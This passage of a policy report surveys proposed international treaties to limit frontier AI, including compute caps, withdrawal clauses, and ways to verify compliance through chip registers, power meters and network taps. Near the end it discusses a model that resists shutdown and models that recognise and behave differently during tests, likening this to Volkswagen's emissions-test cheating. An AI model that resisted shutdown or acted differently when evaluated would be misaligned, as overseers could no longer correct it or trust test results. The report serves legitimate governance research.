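Remote access would reduce the risk, because a provider could limit the size of each job and cut off a customer who broke the rules. But it would also leave the recipient dependent on a foreign company, which many poorer countries want to escape. UNCTAD's shared facility could be a compromise if the users had a say in running it. Velasco and colleagues would cap any single vendor at 25% of a programme's compute, which would reduce dependence but give inspectors more suppliers to watch.

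### Building in order to be paid

If states are paid for restraint, some may announce plans to build something just so they can be paid to stop. Ecuador openly asked for payment for restraint in 2007, when it offered to leave a large oil field under Yasuní National Park untouched if other countries contributed $3.6 billion, half of what it expected the oil to earn. By 2013 it had received about $13 million, and President Rafael Correa abandoned the plan and authorised drilling. Ecuador's offer was probably sincere, and the park is exceptionally rich in wildlife, but donors had reason to fear that paying would invite similar offers from other countries with oil under their forests.

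The Multilateral Fund does not pay to convert factory capacity installed after a cut-off date, so nobody can build a CFC plant in order to be paid for closing it. An AI treaty could likewise refuse to compensate anyone for a data centre begun after negotiations opened.

However, a cut-off date would leave most poor countries with nothing to claim, since they have no large data centres to close. Guyana faced the same difficulty. A baseline that reflects a country's real record rewards those who have already done harm, while a more generous one pays for restraint that might have happened anyway. A treaty could avoid this choice by paying every poorer member the cost of its inspectors and testers, regardless of what it had built, so that a state would gain nothing extra by threatening to build.

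A flat payment for a licensing office would be too small to outbid a determined developer. If a company offered a poor country $200 million a year to host an unlicensed data centre, $3 million would not change the government's mind. Raising the payment to match would again give states an incentive to threaten non-compliance. Stopping the company from getting the chips would be cheaper.

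## Proposed treaties to limit AI design, and what they take from environmental law

Payments and trade restrictions can support a limit on AI design only after states have agreed to that limit. As of December 2026, no treaty in force limits how anyone may build an AI system. Several writers have proposed such a treaty, and one group has drafted a full text. These writers mostly borrow their limits and inspections from arms control, and their institutions and ways of changing the rules later from environmental law.

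### What governments have agreed so far

The nearest thing to a binding AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In late October 2026, the list of parties in the Dutch government's treaty database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, a step the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May.

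The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU has ratified it but is not a member state, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members.

Even in force, the convention would do little to constrain design. Its parties promise to keep the use of AI by public authorities, and by companies acting for them, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other companies, a party can either apply the same principles or take other suitable measures. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU will rely on its AI Act. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use. It would therefore not normally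 cover a dangerous training run until someone used or released the model.

The United Nations has created two AI bodies that can inform or discuss but cannot make binding rules. One is a scientific panel. *Artificial Intelligence and Sustainability Transitions* (Fornabaio, Saloum and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Both deal only with non-military AI.

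Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026 but did not reach a binding agreement on AI. In November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers, agreed only to keep discussing autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a new protocol.

China and the United States also disagree about where a treaty should come from. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mostly by Chinese contributors, proposes a system centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls on AI technology. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI.

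### A compute cap run by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers could do so safely. Scher and colleagues think this might take decades.

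The draft sets limits according to training compute:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval in advance and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.
- Developers may add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to a model that existed before the treaty.

The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is low enough that a centre with 1,000 H100 chips, working at the speed assumed earlier for a national computing centre, would reach it in about a month. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the cap. Governments could not recall models whose files were public, so the draft limits further training instead.

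Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. A developer could therefore do small experiments in private, but a banned run would be very slow.

The United States and China would initially be the only members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under it would track chips and coordinate inspections. Its director could change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve each run in the middle band, wherever it took place, so a French university would need American and Chinese approval to train a medium-sized language model unless its project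 fell under an exemption for something like medical technology.

Enforcement would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt the offending project by other means, and this would apply to states outside the treaty too. Those states would have a strong legal objection, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it.

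Two of the draft's mechanisms resemble the Montreal Protocol's, although Scher and colleagues mostly cite arms treaties as precedents. States outside the agreement could not get AI chips, and the technical body could tighten a limit without a new round of ratification. But under Montreal a two-thirds vote binds even the states that voted against a change, while the draft lets either of two governments block one. Neither government would be likely to join if other states could outvote it.

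The draft's ban on some AI research has no real equivalent in the ozone treaties. Scher and colleagues expect steady gains in training efficiency to erode a fixed cap, such as the 10²⁶ FLOP limit in the earlier example. Sudden advances could erode it too. One estimate they cite is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years of ordinary progress. They would therefore prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

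The Montreal Protocol worked partly because chemists found new methods, but this treaty would fail if AI researchers found them. The closest environmental rule is probably a 2013 amendment to the London Protocol on dumping at sea, which would allow ocean fertilisation experiments only after an official assessment. By 2025, too few states had accepted the amendment for it to take effect.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They reply that a race to superintelligence could put still more power into fewer hands, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks. A government that put the chance at one in ten thousand would weigh them very differently. Scher and colleagues concede that the political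 will does not exist yet, and suggest starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement.

### A treaty that halts development after a failed audit

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let developers keep building more powerful models unless auditors found the risk unacceptable. It would cover civilian and military models above a compute threshold, and they think it would have to include the United States and China.

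They leave the threshold to national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The choice would probably be hard, since two of the proposals they reviewed differ by a factor of ten thousand. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wanted regulation to start at 10²¹ FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI wanted it to start at 10²⁵.

Developers above the threshold would face three kinds of audit. Safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could do the other two, checking whether the model was secure against theft, and whether the company had sound procedures for managing risk and staff who took safety seriously. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, its home state would have to ensure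 that development paused.

The proposal is unclear about the burden of proof. It calls for the institutes to be "convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", but requires a pause only if they determine that it does. An inconclusive test would therefore stop development under the first wording but not the second. Many tests are likely to be inconclusive, and Britain's institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. For most frontier models, the choice of wording might matter more than the exact compute threshold.

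Scholefield and colleagues describe both sides of this argument. Miotti and Wasil would make developers produce positive evidence of safety, as other dangerous industries must, though they admit that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Luca Righetti expects policymakers to need convincing evidence of danger before they act, and suggests designing tests to provide it. For example, testers could give some non-expert volunteers access to a model and see whether they get further towards making a biological weapon than others without it. Righetti's approach would be politically easier for governments, but it lets development continue until someone has built a model dangerous enough to fail the tests.

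A second difficulty is that an institute may be able to examine only models developed in its own country, because the most thorough tests require security clearances and secret information. Other countries would then have to accept its results. The United States and China, for example, would each have to rely on the other's officials to clear the other's models. International inspections could reduce the suspicion this would cause, but both governments would have to open military projects to inspectors.

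### Six years from shared science to a convention

Fornabaio and colleagues, from Columbia University's centre on sustainable investment and the research arm of the Japanese company Hitachi, take more from climate governance than the others do. They propose three stages:

- In years 0–2, the UN's scientific panel and a new international laboratory would build a shared understanding of what AI can do and how dangerous it is. The laboratory would test frontier models.
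- In years 2–4, states would temporarily ban the riskiest research, including training above certain thresholds of compute or capability. They would lift the ban once systems met measurable standards, such as resisting misuse and staying under human control.
- In years 4–6, states would adopt a framework convention with binding core duties. A company would need a certificate to send AI models, data or software across borders.

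If the timeline is counted from the report's publication in May 2026, the ban would come between 2028 and 2030 and the convention by 2032. The report gives no compute figure.

Fornabaio and colleagues put science first because they think governments that mistrust one another are unlikely to agree on a treaty, but that scientists can still cooperate. The history of climate negotiations supports only part of this. The IPCC began work in 1988 and published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the climate convention in 1992. Shared science helped produce a framework quickly, but decades of further assessments have not led to limits that the largest emitters will accept.

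The second stage proposed by Fornabaio and colleagues, a binding ban on training, is harder than its place in the sequence suggests. It would need a treaty, or something very like one, among states that cannot now agree on any binding text. The scientific panel would have two years to change that. Fornabaio and colleagues reason that a narrow agreement is easier to reach than a broad one, which is plausible, but a ban on the most advanced AI research would be narrow only in its wording, because it would restrict the work that the leading powers value most.

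### Rules for the most powerful systems only

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), published by the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, draws on banking regulation instead. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments identified about 30 banks whose failure could endanger the world economy, rather than trying to write one set of rules for every bank. They agreed that these banks should hold extra capital and plan for their own orderly failure.

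An AI agreement on this model would have three layers. The first would be binding and cover loss of human control and the use of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. In the second, states would voluntarily share testing methods and formats for reporting incidents. The third would leave everything else, such as rules on data or online content, to national governments.

The core of Stauffacher's treaty would apply to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶–10²⁷ FLOP and had demonstrated abilities "well beyond the prior state of the art". This compute threshold is 100 to 1,000 times Scher and colleagues' cap, so a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would be illegal under their treaty but exempt from Stauffacher's.

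Taken literally, the second half of the test would exempt some models that are as dangerous as ones the core covers. Suppose the core covers one developer's model because it is far better than any other at attacking power grids. The core would not cover an equally dangerous model that a competitor trained six months later, because that model would not be well beyond the state of the art. Negotiators could avoid this by naming the dangerous abilities.

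Bank regulation is also a doubtful precedent for a binding treaty, because the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors draw up international standards, has no legal authority over states. Its members put the standards into national law, partly because a bank from a poorly supervised country may have trouble operating in other countries' markets. The precedent therefore supports a narrow scope and pressure through market access better than it supports a treaty. Stauffacher also does not specify what developers in the core would have to do, and AI has no obvious equivalent of bank capital, a cushion that regulators can measure and increase.

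Stauffacher is more specific about what other states would get in return. Most countries cannot build frontier AI and would suspect the leaders of "pulling up the ladder". The treaty would therefore include shared regional computing centres, public funding for open models and help with adapting them. This follows the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though Stauffacher admits that many poorer states think the nuclear powers never fully honoured it. The benefits would have to arrive early and be well funded.

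Stauffacher wants states to negotiate all this in the UN's Global Dialogue, with the scientific panel reviewing the threshold. But the proposal's core would cover military harm, which the mandates of both bodies exclude.

### Where the parts come from

The four proposals draw on these sources:

| Proposal | Compute figure | From environmental law, or similar to it | From other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
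| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval from 10²² | No chips for outsiders; limits that change without ratification | Caps, declarations and inspections from arms control |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes would decide | Regular scientific assessments | Audits from nuclear safety; inspections from the chemical weapons treaty; customer checks from banking |
| Fornabaio and colleagues | None given | Scientific panel, framework convention and trade measures | Temporary ban from biological and chemical weapons treaties; shared laboratory from physics |
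| Stauffacher | 10²⁶–10²⁷ FLOP plus demonstrated capability | Very little | Narrow scope from bank regulation; access bargain from the nuclear treaty |

None of the proposed treaties bases its limit on an environmental model, such as Kyoto's national budgets, the targets that states set themselves under Paris, or a cap derived from a scientific boundary. This is probably sensible, since environmental limits mostly control a total to which everyone contributes, while the proposed treaties are meant to prevent a single event. Arms treaties offer more precedent for that, although they usually cover weapons that governments own, and private companies build most frontier AI.

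### A framework first, or one narrow rule?

A framework convention would let governments agree on aims and institutions now and add limits later. According to Scholefield and colleagues, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas worry that separate treaties on separate AI problems would produce inconsistent rules. One framework could cover safety, research and the sharing of benefits, with firm duties where governments agree and looser ones elsewhere. To keep the framework from remaining without specific limits, they would list the intended protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each.

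This approach worked for ozone, where the Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna Convention after two and a half years. For climate, the Kyoto Protocol's targets took legal effect 13 years after the framework convention. The ozone negotiators had advantages, such as American self-interest, that a timetable in the treaty text could not create.

The Council of Europe's convention also shows that general language does not guarantee quick consent. Negotiators kept its duties general and exempted defence, yet after more than two years it still had only one ratification. Some of the delay is ordinary, because many governments need their parliament's approval before ratifying a treaty.

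The case for a narrow rule is that negotiators can finish it sooner and everyone can see whether a state has accepted it, whereas a state can join a framework and decline every protocol. A narrow rule can also set the definite duty that enforcement requires. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most treaties outside trade and finance had failed to produce their intended effects, and that enforcement was the design feature most likely to help.

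But a narrow rule can become a substitute for a broader one. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, after years of failing to agree on a complete ban. They left out underground tests because these were hard to detect. Fallout fell sharply, but the three countries moved their tests underground and went on developing new warheads for decades. States did not adopt a complete ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force. A treaty that capped only training compute might likewise push developers towards better methods, or towards giving existing models more computing time for each answer.

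For frontier AI, a narrow rule still looks like the better start. In a framework open to every state, members would spend much of their time on subjects that most of them care about more, such as access and jobs, while the few states that could build dangerous systems continued developing them. A compute cap alone would be out of date within a year or two, so the first treaty would need a technical body and a way to adjust the limit, as the Montreal Protocol had. A broader convention on benefits could follow, but the leading powers might lose interest in it once they had the rule they wanted.

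### Deciding when the limits should end

A limit on AI development also needs a way to end, because most of its supporters want the benefits of advanced AI eventually. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in the ozone treaties, the Paris Agreement and six arms treaties. None of these treaties contains a test for deciding that it has achieved its goal and can lapse. Their rules on ending mainly cover how a state may leave before then.

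Environmental treaties have little reason to specify when their limits should end. The ban on CFCs should stay even after the ozone layer recovers, because new CFCs would damage it again and there is little demand for them. Members of a treaty capping AI, however, would give up some benefits every year the cap lasted, so they would argue about lifting it from the first day.

Finke proposes four criteria for judging a condition that would relax the limits:

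- Accuracy means that the condition is met only when the risk has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents try to block it.
- Preservation of sovereignty means that a state keeps a realistic way out if its own assessment changes.
- Verifiability means that all parties can see whether the condition has been met.
- Precedent means that similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

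This is Finke's order of importance, on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke then rates the main options:

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a state leave | Low | High | Low | Medium |
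| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that the parties specify later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Progress in safety is the most accurate test, but nobody knows how to define sufficient progress. Finke considers asking a council of experts, requiring mathematical proof that a system is safe, or requiring that paid testers fail to make it produce harmful output, but does not recommend any of these as sufficient.

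Under Finke's solution, the limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which development could safely resume. It would take account of AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

Finke takes this two-step structure from the Vienna Convention on ozone, which left the restrictions until later. Because AI is moving so fast, Finke would instead impose the restrictions immediately and postpone the hardest part, which is deciding how to lift them. The recommended option is the only one without a rating for accuracy, the criterion that Finke ranks highest.

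If the parties disagreed, Finke's treaty would run out, because extending it requires agreement. The member keenest to resume could wait for that to happen, and its companies could stockpile chips in the meantime. Scher and colleagues would keep their ban until, among other things, researchers had a several-year record of keeping AI to its intended goals. Because the Executive Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could then keep the ban in place indefinitely.

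Whaling shows how a suspension pending scientific review can go wrong. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, and promised to reconsider by 1990 after a review by its scientists. They developed a cautious method for setting catches, which the commission endorsed in 1994 but never used. The scientists had largely answered the question they were given, but many members had come to oppose commercial whaling altogether, so the commission no longer agreed on what the suspension was for. Lifting it required a three-quarters majority. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. An AI treaty could meet the same problem if some members joined for fear of human extinction and others for fear of unemployment.

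### Four months' notice

A state might also want to leave while the limits still applied. If a treaty has no clause on withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally does not let a party leave, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances as a ground for leaving, but only in narrow cases. Finke thinks this might apply if an outsider had a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

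States can leave environmental treaties such as the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties without giving a reason, but they must wait three or four years after the treaty takes effect and then give a year's notice. Arms treaties often require a state to explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but let it leave sooner. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six, and the United States withdrew under that clause in 2002.

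Finke recommends the arms-control form, with four months' notice of withdrawal. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began would be free of the limit by the time the outsider could start training. About 70% of 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods.

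The calculation assumes that members notice the construction at once. If the outsider broke ground in January and a member found out in March, the outsider could begin training in May and the member in July. A still shorter notice period would solve that problem, but it would also help a member that had prepared in secret and wanted to surprise the rest.

Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. But that treaty also let any party end it from the end of 1936 with two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934, in time to end it on the earliest possible date. Although the late exit date did not stop Japan from leaving, it held the naval powers to limits on their largest ships for almost 15 years.

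## Can compliance be checked? Emissions compared with AI development

The naval powers of the 1920s could count one another's battleships, because battleships took years to build in large dockyards. Verification, or outside checking that a state or company keeps its promises, is harder for greenhouse gases and may be harder still for AI models. Climate and ozone treaties rely mainly on states' own reports, which scientists can sometimes check by measuring the air.

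### National reports and expert review

Officials compile a national greenhouse gas inventory mostly by multiplying the amount of an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by the gas each unit typically releases. If a country's power stations burn 10 million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the inventory records 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. This works well for fuel, because companies weigh it and governments tax it, but less well for methane leaking from a pipeline.

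The inventory is part of the report that each party to the Paris Agreement must submit every two years. Jigme (2026), in *Transparency Outlook*, counted 129 submitted reports as of February 2026, more than a year after the first deadline. Experts reviewed 50 of them in 2025. The next round is due by 31 December 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*.

The reviewers compare each report with common guidelines, question the government and recommend improvements. PATPA's *The Technical Expert Review (TER)* (2026), a set of training slides, warns governments that a review turns up many small inconsistencies, some of which they can't fix for lack of data or money. EnviroNews Nigeria reports that reviews are supposed to be "non-intrusive and respectful of national sovereignty".

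Reviewers also leave some important judgements to the government under review. For targets that depend on outside help, UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) tells review teams not to assess whether the help arrived, because each state assesses this for itself. The agreement's compliance committee can take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a report if the state consents, but in May 2026 the reviewers and the committee were still working out which inconsistencies would qualify.

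This system can catch a careless report. It is much less likely to catch a factory that nobody reported.

### Measuring the air

Satellites can now find large methane leaks without the operator's help. UNEP combines data from more than 30 satellite instruments, uses AI to pick out likely leaks, has an analyst confirm each one, and then alerts the company and the government. UNEP's climate director, Martin Krause, said in UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) that "the challenge is no longer finding emissions but acting on them." UN News' *Most major methane leak alerts ignored despite climate threat* (2025) reports that companies and governments acted on only about 12% of alerts. The UN Secretary-General has asked for 80%.

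A methane alert is usually not an accusation of breaking a treaty, since no treaty forbids the leak. The response was much stronger when scientists found unexplained emissions of CFC-11, a gas that every government had agreed to stop producing.

### The CFC-11 case

By 2010 governments were reporting that CFC production had ended worldwide. CFC-11 was still leaking from old insulating foam and cooling equipment, but scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster as these stocks ran down. Instead, the decline slowed from 2013.

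Scientists can work out emissions from such a change because they know roughly how fast CFC-11 breaks down. The air holds about 5 million tonnes of it and loses about 2%, or 100,000 tonnes, a year. If the total falls by only 1% in a year, or 50,000 tonnes, new emissions must have replaced the other 50,000. If it falls by 0.5%, or 25,000 tonnes, emissions must have been about 75,000 tonnes. The real calculation also corrects for winds, which can change the readings for several years.

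In 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported the rise in CFC-11 emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn air rich in CFC-11 also carried other industrial gases, which suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, narrowed down the source with frequent readings from two stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Concentrations there jump when a plume of pollution passes. The researchers used weather models to trace the plumes to their origin, and concluded that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong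 and Hebei and accounted for at least 40–60% of the worldwide rise.

Leaks from old equipment could not easily explain an increase of this size. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside CFC-11, also rose and fell in a similar pattern. This suggested that someone was making new CFCs. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says its investigators had meanwhile found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese makers of polyurethane foam (EIA, 2021).

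China inspected its factories in late 2018 and 2019 and announced tougher enforcement. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives the emissions before, during and after the violation, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (China), 2014–2018 (world) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

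Estimates of global CFC-11 emissions are uncertain largely because scientists do not know exactly how long the gas lasts in the air. This uncertainty affects each year's estimate in much the same way, so they can measure changes in emissions more precisely than totals. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) estimate that emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, over that year. They think enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall, which came too early for the pandemic to explain it.

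Chinese inspectors found far less CFC-11 production than the air measurements implied. The government had the power to enter any factory in the country, but it seems to have missed most of the production, or at least did not report it, while two stations in neighbouring countries detected its effects.

The measurements had limits too. Five years passed between the first rise in emissions and the announcement. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the later fall, plus or minus 30 percentage points, and nobody has located the rest because large parts of the world have no suitable stations. Scientists also could not measure production directly, because most of the gas was probably still inside the foam, which will keep leaking for many years. Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported factories made 25,000–100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018.

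Governments have been slow to fill the gaps in the monitoring network. In November 2026 the parties to the Montreal Protocol discussed new stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on arrangements for the host countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat. To investigate the unexplained emissions of HFC-23, the parties encouraged states to share measurements voluntarily.

### Compute: buildings, chips and meters

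AI has no equivalent of the station at Gosan. A training run leaves nothing distinctive in the air, and the finished model is a file. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte, so it fits on a drive the size of a phone. Someone could copy the file without leaving any trace that a foreign government could find.

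Training the model is a more physical process. Scholefield and colleagues cite a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that others can find it, withhold it and count it. Of the four kinds of design constraint, a limit on compute therefore provides the best evidence for checking compliance.

Large data centres are visible from space and use a lot of electricity. An H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. A cluster of 100,000, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, needs 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A developer willing to take a year could do the same run with about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, no more than many factories use. The 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would let anyone own privately draw about 22 kilowatts, the same as a street charger for electric cars.

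Satellites become less useful as the cap gets lower. Since 2025 the research group Epoch AI has estimated the size of major American data centres from satellite images, building permits and company announcements, but the owners of these sites advertise them. A state could put a smaller, secret cluster in a warehouse or underground, and even a good photograph of the cooling equipment does not show what the chips inside are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that rogue data centres appear difficult to find and recommends tracking the chips themselves.

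A chip register would record each advanced chip when it left the factory, and its owner and location after that. Inspectors would not need to see every chip. Suppose a state has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that they choose none of the missing ones is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Sampling works only for registered chips, so registration has to begin at the factory. Chips sold before the treaty would need a separate count, and some are already hard to find. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Such a wide range suggests that governments track these chips poorly.

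Timing signals could also help to verify where chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, though it does not show what the chip is computing. By December 2025 Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install, and some members of the US Congress wanted to require location checks for exported chips.

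According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors have to confirm both that declared computing is what the developer says it is and that nobody is doing undeclared computing in known data centres or on hidden chips. The paper proposes six layers of evidence, so that a cheat who defeated one would probably be caught by another. Some layers would use functions built into the chips, some would use separate devices attached to them, and some would rely on people, including whistleblowers.

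One of the separate devices is a network tap, which records the data passing between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas answering customers' questions takes smaller groups that can work independently. To check that a declared training run was genuine, inspectors could have the developer save copies of the model at intervals. They would then choose one interval, repeat its training steps on secure chips and see whether the result matched the next saved copy, allowing for small rounding differences.

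Power meters could show whether a cluster did more work than its owner declared. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, running at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, does about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. If inspectors can estimate that total only to within 5%, the owner could hide 5 × 10²³ FLOP a month. That is only 0.5% of a 10²⁶ FLOP cap, but a developer could reach Scher and colleagues' cap of 10²⁴ with two months of hidden work.

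Much of this equipment still needs development, and a state would have to trust devices that a rival had helped to design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists methods that will be ready in time only if research on them begins early. It also considers a simpler restriction, which is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. With slow enough connections, a data centre could still serve customers but would struggle to train a large model. Inspectors can check cables and switches more easily than software.

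### What inspectors have achieved elsewhere

No treaty yet gives foreign inspectors access to AI data centres, so the evidence on inspection comes from weapons agreements. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) compare five arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses. They conclude that inspection powers have been vital to the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies, and that the lack of them undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of that convention until defectors exposed the programme.

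Five cases can't prove that inspection caused compliance, since states may accept inspectors mainly where they already intend to comply. Inspectors also needed outside information, as when an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 and the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed the violation afterwards. An AI treaty would probably need whistleblowers as much as metering equipment, especially to detect a secret project employing hundreds of engineers.

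The chemical weapons treaty lets a member demand an inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, and the target may not refuse, but no member has ever used this power. Countries can lose the right to inspect when relations worsen. Russia stopped American inspections of its nuclear forces in 2022 and suspended its part in the New START treaty in 2023, although both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads.

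Protecting trade secrets may be a bigger obstacle to verifying compliance for AI than for factories. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a plan for verifying the biological weapons ban partly to protect companies' proprietary information. An inspector who memorises part of a chemical plant's layout learns something useful, but one who gets a copy of a frontier model has the product itself. Many proposals therefore rely on sealed devices that would report only whether a developer had complied.

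A limit on training data, such as the one Moonshot adopted for Kimi K3.1 Pro, gives inspectors much less evidence than a limit on compute, because chips use about the same power whether the text they process concerns gardening or malware. Inspectors would have to search the data, which developers guard closely, and then repeat parts of the training to confirm that the developer had used that data.

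### Capabilities and required properties

Testing can show that a model has a banned ability. If a model breaks into a well-protected test network, testers have good evidence that it can attack similar networks. If it fails to break in, it might lack the ability, or the testers might have asked in the wrong way. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can alter a model's score considerably, and that nobody can foresee every dangerous ability or every situation in which it might do harm.

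Rare failures are a problem even for a perfect test. Suppose a model resists being shut down once in every 10,000 attempts. The chance that 1,000 independent tests all go well is:

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

Testers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A company that ran a million copies of the model might see it many times in a day.

This calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that newer Claude models more often said they were being tested. Good behaviour from a model that recognises a test is weak evidence of how it will behave when it does not think it is being tested.

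Environmental regulators have faced this problem with cars. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel vehicles that detected official emissions tests and reduced nitrogen oxide emissions during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment attached, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015.

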